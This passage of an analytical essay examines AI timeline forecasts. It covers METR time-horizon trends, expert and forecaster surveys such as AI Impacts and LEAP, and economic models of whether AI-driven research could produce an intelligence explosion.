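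Very long horizons are also hard to define. According to AI Productivity, Cotra expects horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 but thinks the concept "starts to break down" at that length, because a month-long software project consists of dozens of smaller jobs that agents can do in parallel. METR leaves out tasks that split up easily, and would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task. METR could therefore run out of suitable tasks well before it reaches tasks that take a year.

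A steady exponential trend probably isn't enough to produce Kokotajlo's dates. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would take nearly 11 more doublings. At four months each, that would take until about September 2029, over a year later than the April median of mid-2028. Most of the difference presumably comes from expecting growth to speed up.

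One argument for faster-than-exponential growth in AI time horizons is that people also fail more often at longer tasks. If an AI is better than people at one-hour tasks, and its success rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer, it will beat them at longer tasks too, so its horizon measured against people is infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before that point. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at four months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold over the same period.

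The evidence for this is mixed. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thinks that AI's success rate now falls with task length about as slowly as people's does. But the contributor calls the trend noisy, and it became statistically significant across companies only with Claude Opus 4.5. METR found that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than one that shoots up to infinity. Growth has been faster since 2024, but this may be a one-off effect of developers starting to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. It still gives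 a median forecast of three years to AGI.

### From coding tasks to economic judgement

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and says the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased. METR acknowledges that every task can be scored automatically, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that a single mistake rarely causes failure. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with several hours on METR's scale.

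Naam calculates that the horizon extrapolated from benchmarks is 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one. That gap is about five doublings, so at the 131-day rate it would by itself delay automation by less than two years. Naam's more serious objection is that the real horizon is growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

One reason to expect uneven progress is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check an answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use where success is vague or takes years to confirm. METR's November tests included two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

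In economics, a program can check whether code reproduces a published table, so AI may well improve at preparing data and running estimates as fast as it does at coding. But a program cannot check advice on the minimum wage, which takes years to judge. Developers could instead train a model on the opinions of expert graders, but it would also learn their mistakes, which can be as widely shared as the 1940s consensus on the minimum wage.

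AI could still reach expert-level economic judgement by 2046 despite slower feedback. Suppose that AI's horizon for giving economic advice were a thousand times shorter than its horizon for coding. Closing that gap would take ten doublings, or a little over five years even at METR's slowest rate of one doubling every 196 days. Twenty years is enough to close almost any fixed gap, provided that judgement improves exponentially at a similar rate. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields besides software, though the horizons differ widely. However, it can measure such a trend only where it can score success. Forecasters cannot yet extrapolate from the number of useful AI-designed tests because it is still zero.

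## Timelines drawn from surveys of experts and forecasters

Forecasters can extend a trend only where someone has measured it. A survey can also cover work that nobody knows how to score, because respondents weigh everything they know and name a date. But small changes in the wording of the question can move that date by decades.

### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when there will be a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. According to *FAQ* (2025) by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, the first two rounds covered two venues and the later two covered six, and the questions were almost identical each time. Some respondents also estimate when machines will be able to carry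 out every occupation.

| Round | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Across this series of surveys, the expected wait for HLMI has fallen by much more than the time that passed, contrary to the old joke, repeated in ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), that human-level AI is always twenty years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the wait at 45 years, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put it at 36.6. By December 2024 it was about 18 years. The biggest change came between the second and third rounds, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT.

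The 2042 date comes from answers that were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026. The researchers had responded only three months after OpenAI released o1. They had not seen any of the models that have since done well at forecasting or freelance work, so a new round would probably give an earlier date.

### How the wording moves the date

An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. A consistent forecaster would therefore expect the occupations milestone no later than the tasks milestone, but the researchers put it 56 years later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the 2023 round, called the survey "full of contradictions" (Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*). Individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts assigns versions of its questions at random. But random assignment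 also means that the group asked about tasks and the group asked about occupations should have had similar views, so most of the gap must come from the difference between the questions.

Researchers may not take "every task" literally. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about specific shares of the tasks that humans do for pay. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90 percent of these tasks within 25 years, and even odds that it could automate 99 percent within 50. A researcher who reads "every task" as "nearly every task" would therefore give a much earlier date than one who takes it literally.

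Asking for probabilities instead of dates also changes the forecasts substantially. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years in which the chance of HLMI will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw 2023 answers, the median respondent in the first group expected a 50 percent chance within 20 years, or by 2043. The second group's median was 30 percent within 20 years and 50 percent within 40 years, or by 2063.

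So two random halves of the same population gave answers twenty years apart. Anchoring may be part of the reason, since a list of dates that ends 40 years away could lead respondents to think 40 years is a reasonable wait. Nobody knows which version is closer to what researchers believe, and the published date combines both.

### From thousands of answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's points to get a probability for every year, then averages these probabilities across respondents. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

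The mean forecast can differ a lot from the typical one. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 5, 20 and 90 percent. The mean is 38 percent, but the median is 20. In the 2023 survey, the median chance that machines could do every occupation within twenty years was 2 percent, but a minority gave high figures that raised the mean to 12 percent.

Averaging years instead of probabilities would be much worse. The mean answer for when the chance of automating every occupation would reach 10 percent was about 500,000 years away, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

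The fitted curves also cause errors. AI Impacts used a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98 percent. Adamczewski found that more flexible curves barely changed the overall result. Merging the task and occupation questions and using medians mattered far more, moving the 2023 survey's date from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and only moderate confidence in merging the questions. The 2047 date is therefore one of several defensible summaries of the same answers.

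### LEAP's eighth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The experts gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Together, these forecasts imply roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2046. The superforecasters gave the same chance of agreement but a median year of 2047, which implies a chance slightly under 40 percent.

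These figures are only illustrations. Nobody gave a forecast for 2046, and the experts' figure assumes their probability rises in a straight line between 2039 and 2050. Both estimates also multiply one median by another, which can mislead. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50, 80 and 95 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2046, if it comes before 2100, at 40, 10 and 90 percent respectively. The medians are 80 and 40 percent, which multiply to 32 percent. But multiplying each expert's two numbers gives 20, 8 and 86 percent, with a median of 20 percent.

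In the same wave, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach on METR's tests by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. Other reports put it at about 4 hours, which would already exceed all three medians.

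Simple extrapolation would have been more accurate. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR measured since 2023, it would have reached nearly 6 hours by the end of the year.

LEAP has also asked whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Experts disagreed widely in 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them gave a chance of about 81 percent or more, and another quarter gave about 30 percent or less. The question was answered little more than a year later, in November 2026, with an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

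Panelists have changed their minds slowly. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP often asks panelists to predict what the panel will conclude. Nobody can look up whether AGI exists the way they can look up the unemployment rate, so a future panel vote gives the question a definite answer. The vote also lets the institute reward accurate forecasters, but this design led to a mistake in 2025.

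The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute at first reported as a 23 percent chance that the scenario would occur.

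Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is certain that 23 percent of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23 percent while believing it has no chance of winning the vote. Another panelist might answer 23 percent because they see a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose it. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose that scenario.

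The critics also thought the slow scenario was far too advanced to be the lowest option. It included household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose it as the closest match. That is true, but calling such a future "slow" may have encouraged panelists to raise their forecasts. Progress since then has made "slow" a more reasonable label for the programming part. By February 2026, METR's estimates had Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, though those tasks are tidier than freelance jobs.

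The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the first mistake, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that a system meets the definition. Its date is still the date of that agreement, which might come years after a system first meets the definition, since checking 90 percent of the tasks in every desk job would be a huge project.

People disagree about whether current systems are already AGI. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3 percent of researchers thought AGI already existed. Playtech reports that another 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five, which brings the total to 66 percent. Yet 52.4 percent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The two groups must overlap by at least 18 percent of respondents, who must believe that the breakthrough has already happened or will happen within about five years.

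### Company leaders and forecasting groups

The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates than the LEAP panel. ABC Money lists a forecast of 2026 or 2027 from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and "probably 3–5 years" from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its Astra model, company president Greg Brockman hinted that the AGI era might be starting, according to Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*.

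AI companies gain from their leaders' forecasts, which attract investors and staff. But the leaders also see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders don't, so their views are still evidence. Over the 18 months to October 2026, they were only a little too optimistic, while most other groups underestimated progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

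A looser standard for AGI could explain part of the difference. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, has said that AI already has "enough general intelligence" to produce many useful applications. A system could easily meet that description without having expert-level judgement on economic questions such as the minimum wage.

Forecasts from groups with no products to sell vary widely. ABC Money reports that the Metaculus community's date for "strong" AGI was about November 2033 as of early 2026, and that the group Samotsvety gave AGI a 10 percent chance by 2026 and a 50 percent chance by 2041.

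The earliest date in the table below comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters moved their dates much earlier in November because of METR's finding about the pace at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had given such an AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

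| Group | When they answered | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus community | Early 2026 | Strong AGI | 2033 |
| Samotsvety | January 2026 | AGI | 2041 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if the panel agrees by 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if the panel agrees by 2100 | 2050 |

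### Who answers

The response rate to the AI Impacts survey fell from 21 percent in 2016 to 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, when 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) worried that researchers who think little about AI's risks had ignored the 2023 invitation. Similarly, if researchers who expect HLMI before 2042 were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they could make up half of the respondents but only a third of all researchers.

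Grace's team took sensible precautions against selective response. The invitation did not reveal the exact topic, the team paid respondents and sent reminders, and in 2023 it compared the demographics of people who replied with those of people who did not. Hiding the topic is probably the most useful precaution, because people are less likely to decline a survey over its topic if they don't know what it is. Comparing demographics helps less, since researchers of the same age and nationality can disagree completely about AI. Grace also notes that a similar survey by another team got a response rate of only 4 percent.

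Survey results also depend on who is invited. In the 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two mainstream AI conferences. People who expect human-level AI soon are presumably more likely to attend a conference about it. The AI Impacts survey has a bias in the other direction. Portfolio reports that it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the team uses to find people to invite.

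Superforecasters have no career in AI to protect and have proved their skill on other subjects, though mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years. A forecaster who gives a date such as 2047 must wait two decades to learn whether it was right, and has little to gain if it was.

### Why the dates differ by twenty years

Differences in wording and timing could account for much of the spread, but LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what will happen, as their forecasts for METR's tests show. The median LEAP expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2030. If the length of tasks AI can complete at that success rate kept doubling every 131 days from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it would reach eight hours around March 2027. Reaching eight hours only in mid-2030 would mean doubling about every 21 months.

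That slowdown makes a large difference to later dates. Getting from 1.5 hours to a 2,000-hour working year takes a little over ten doublings. AI would get there in early 2030 if each doubling took 131 days, but not until about 2044 if each took 21 months. So two people who agree about every measurement so far can differ by fourteen years because one expects the trend to continue and the other expects it to slow down soon. The experts may not have had a 21-month doubling time in mind, because a median date also reflects the chance that progress stalls completely. But METR's results since the survey have shown no sign of such a slowdown in coding.

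The rest of the disagreement is about whether other abilities will keep up with coding, and good coding results do little to settle it. Someone who expects AI systems that do research better than any human in 2027 will probably expect them to solve the remaining problems quickly, including the ones that now make AI a poor judge of open-ended work. A person who thinks those problems need years of real-world feedback may expect the last few percent of tasks to take decades, as the conference attendees did in 2018.

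LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so it includes economists. Anyone who gives AGI a one-in-three chance by 2046 must therefore give at least the same chance to AI that beats an economist in the top tenth at 90 percent of the job. The chance should probably be higher, because AI could reach that level in economics years before it does in the hardest desk job. However, the definition leaves out up to a tenth of an economist's tasks, which could include choosing which questions to study.

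## The theory of an intelligence explosion

People who expect AI to overcome its remaining weaknesses quickly often argue that better AI will speed up AI research, which will in turn produce better AI. The argument is about sixty years old, but economists have only recently tried to measure whether this feedback is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

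I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
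4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Anyone who accepts that such a machine is possible has to accept the first three steps. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because the improvements might shrink with each new machine. Good seems to have thought the fourth step obvious. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to design a better one.

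The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version, which shows a sceptic exactly what there is to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three premises:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, within centuries.
- Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
- Within decades of *that*, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

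Each premise applies only if nothing stops AI developers, or the AI itself, from using their abilities. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could stop them.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan ahead should be able to do it faster. The second premise requires a method that developers can keep improving. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot keep refining it to produce ever more intelligent children. Machine learning, which developers use to build today's AI, is much easier to extend. AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for over a century, so human ability does not seem to be a natural stopping point.

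The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could easily be false. Suppose that a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, with the gains continuing to halve. Every machine would design a better one, as Good expected, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

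### The feedback loop as an equation

Economists who study research use an equation that can represent both outcomes. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a given computer can do with it, and let *L* be research effort. Software then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c L*^λ *A*^φ

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each 1 percent improvement takes more research than the last.

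When people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, *L* depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *L* with a multiple of *A* makes the rate of improvement proportional to *A* to the power λ + φ. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *A* to the power λ + φ − 1, so as software improves, it rises if λ + φ is above 1 and falls if λ + φ is below 1.

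The table shows how far *A* gets if it starts at 1 and initially grows at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| Time | λ + φ = 0.8 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.7 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 5.0 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | Infinite |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | – |

If λ + φ = 1.5, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)², which becomes infinite at two years. If λ + φ = 0.8, the solution is *A* = (1 + 0.2*t*)⁵, which keeps rising, but its growth rate halves to 50 percent over the first five years.

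Researchers usually state the condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/(1 − φ) is called the "returns to research". When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to λ + φ > 1. Each doubling of research effort eventually produces *r* doublings of software quality. If λ and φ are both 0.75, *r* is 3, so doubling research effort eventually makes software eight times as good, which allows eight times as many AI researchers. If both are 0.4, *r* is 0.67, and the same doubling allows only 1.6 times as many AI researchers.

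### What it means for the equation to diverge

A divergence means that growth would keep speeding up until something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of computers, limited it. The equation does not show how much progress happens before then.

A divergence can also be slow. It takes 1/(*g* × (λ + φ − 1)) years, where *g* is the starting annual growth rate as a fraction, so 100 percent is 1. At that starting rate, if λ + φ were 1.05 instead of 1.5, the wait would be twenty years instead of two, and the growth rate would only have doubled after ten years.

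Even in the two-year case, progress is only slightly faster than usual for most of the period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that developers have increased the computation used for training four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms have made it go about three times as far each year. Together, these multiply to at least a twelvefold gain a year. At that rate, a 400-fold improvement in software is worth about 2.4 years of ordinary progress. In the worked case, software reaches that point after 1.9 years, then makes nearly two more years' worth of progress in the next 33 days.

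The starting speed also matters a great deal, because an *r* below 1 rules out a runaway process but not a year of very rapid progress. If a company replaced its researchers with far more AI researchers, progress might jump to 500 percent a year. With λ + φ = 0.8, progress would then slow down, but software would still become 32 times better in the first year rather than over five years.

### Estimates of the returns to research

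When research effort and software quality have both grown steadily for years, *r* is roughly the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these figures, 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

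Other researchers have estimated *r* from several kinds of software. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) based a simulation on similar evidence. Tadepalli compares these estimates with one by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho for chess programs and two by Ho and Whitfill.

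| Estimate | Kind of software | Central *r* | Range | Gain from doubling research (central *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.8-fold |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2.1-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.3-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.4-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.7-fold |
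| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 | – |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power used for experiments and assume that total effort has tripled each year. With that figure, Tadepalli's efficiency estimate would give an *r* of 0.84, which is below 1.

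Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can do all AI research, then vary the initial speed-up, the losses from working in parallel, the distance to the limits of software, and *r*. In Forethought's summary of the paper, they estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. If ordinary progress is twelvefold a year, software would have to improve about 1,700-fold to match three years of it and about 60 billion-fold to match ten. The larger improvement is plausible only if today's software is extremely inefficient.

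### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas on. If software improves while the stock of computers stays fixed, there will be more and more researchers per machine. The outcome then depends on whether extra thought can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this with a standard formula for combining two inputs. If *K* is research computing power and *L* is the work of researchers, human or AI, effective research effort is

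*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power, and σ (sigma) is the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ *L*^(1−γ). The table shows research effort with equal weights and *K* fixed at 1.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
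| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, even ten thousand times as many researchers can't triple research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ + φ must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1, and in that case a fixed team of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

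One estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If that relative price halves and firms respond by using four times as much computing power per employee, σ is 2. The estimate was 2.58, so researchers could easily substitute for computing power.

But experiments on leading models also get more expensive as those models grow. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could afford, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

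With only 27 observations, the data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every firm's research computing power was always a third of what it used for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant, so the lower estimate could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is fragile too, because changing how they calculated the price of computing power lowered it to 0.89, just below the crucial value of 1.

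The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-scale test, and AI might get better at choosing and interpreting them. The bottleneck could also be far off. If computing power has a weight of only 0.1 in the formula and σ is 0.5, research effort can still rise tenfold before it levels off.

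A harder objection to answer is that past software progress may have depended on growing computing power. Some improvements help a large model much more than a small one. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. If only that 2.6-fold gain counted, *r* would be about 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic, since developers already have computers large enough to benefit from scale-dependent improvements. But they could not count on ever-larger computers to make new ideas more useful.

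### Waiting for experiments and training runs

Some research takes time no matter how many people work on it. If each training run takes three months, for example, there can be at most four new generations of models a year.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten experiments and training runs. If software became ten times as efficient, a company could train a model as good as its current one in nine days instead of ninety. It could also split the gain evenly between speed and quality, training a better model in about 28 days with the equivalent of about three times the current computation. Retraining would therefore use up part of each gain and slow the feedback, but each cycle could still be shorter than the last. Companies can also make some improvements without training from scratch, such as making a finished model run more efficiently.

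This reply works less well for experiments whose length depends on the outside world. For example, a test of whether a new model helps laboratory scientists cannot finish before their laboratory work does.

### Harder ideas and resistant tasks

*r* already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, though critics often raise this as a separate objection. AI developers can make some gains only once, such as removing duplicate text from their training data or correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. They have used up many such gains, and historical estimates of *r* reflect this. But the estimates can't show whether *r* will stay the same. If easy ideas run out faster than they did in the past, *r* may soon fall below 1, even if it is above 1 when the feedback loop starts.

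The simple equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Taken literally, Tadepalli points out, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. For an explosion to occur in this model, the cost of running AI must fall fast enough for the number of automated researchers to keep growing, and the share of tasks that need a person must also shrink fast enough.

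If AI could do 90 percent of research tasks at unlimited speed, and no task could substitute for another, all the human researchers would move to the remaining tenth and research could go at most ten times faster. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times. An explosion therefore does not require full automation, as long as the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking and the limit keeps rising.

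To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that comes from extra computing power, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for this requirement, well above the necessary 1. The return for the efficiency requirement is 1.07, barely above that threshold.

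Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both requirements held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges, and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

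The figure of 3.45 is probably too high, because length is not the only thing that makes a task hard to automate. For example, models failed to design useful tests for METR, and nothing suggests that the length of the task was the reason. If humans still have to choose what to investigate, that could slow the rest of the research.

Partial automation may therefore produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation. If AI cuts the computation needed for one by a factor of a thousand but cannot improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model.

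Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that, for acceleration to sustain itself before AI can do all the research, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, so the feedback is about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be, though it seems to be getting stronger.

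### How far software could improve

Physics limits how much any computer can do, and some kinds of software are already much closer to their own limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the code that runs a model's basic calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast.

The human brain suggests that AI could learn more efficiently. If Cotra's lifetime anchor is right, a person's brain performs less than a tenth as much computation by adulthood as outside estimates give for training GPT-4. Software might also become more efficient than the brain, but nobody has good evidence about by how much. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a co-author described interviewing people about how far software could surpass the brain and called the resulting estimates "especially speculative". The co-author accepted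 that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows, which makes both a small explosion and a very large one more likely than the published figures suggest.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two more feedback loops, both involving hardware. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it helps to produce more of them. Either could continue after software had reached its limits, but probably more slowly, because building and equipping factories takes time.

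### The philosophical dispute

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for a singularity rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". Thorstad disputes the claim, defended by Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This claim needs strong evidence, because improvement in most fields gets harder over time and runs into bottlenecks.

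The criticism weakens the case for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis partly by comparing Turing with an average person, since a modest difference in ability seems to explain why one invented the computer and the other invents nothing important. But Turing built on other people's mathematics, and a comparison between two humans is weak evidence about whether the returns to intelligence would persist over many generations of machines.

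Chalmers's partial answer is that the thesis need not hold forever. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. However, there is no scale of intelligence on which "a hundred times" has an agreed meaning, and Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

The economic version avoids this problem by measuring efficiency instead. It also supplies some of the evidence that Thorstad says is missing. Most central estimates of *r* are near or above 1, which is enough to reject the view that a runaway process is far-fetched, but not enough to show that one will happen. The evidence is even weaker on whether more efficient software would become vastly more intelligent.

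Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle, because people might choose not to build such machines, or the machines might choose not to build their successors. No estimate of *r* accounts for that possibility. In *The singularity: A reply to commentators* (2012), which answers 26 responses to the original article, Chalmers still held that superintelligence would arrive within centuries unless an obstacle of this kind prevented it.

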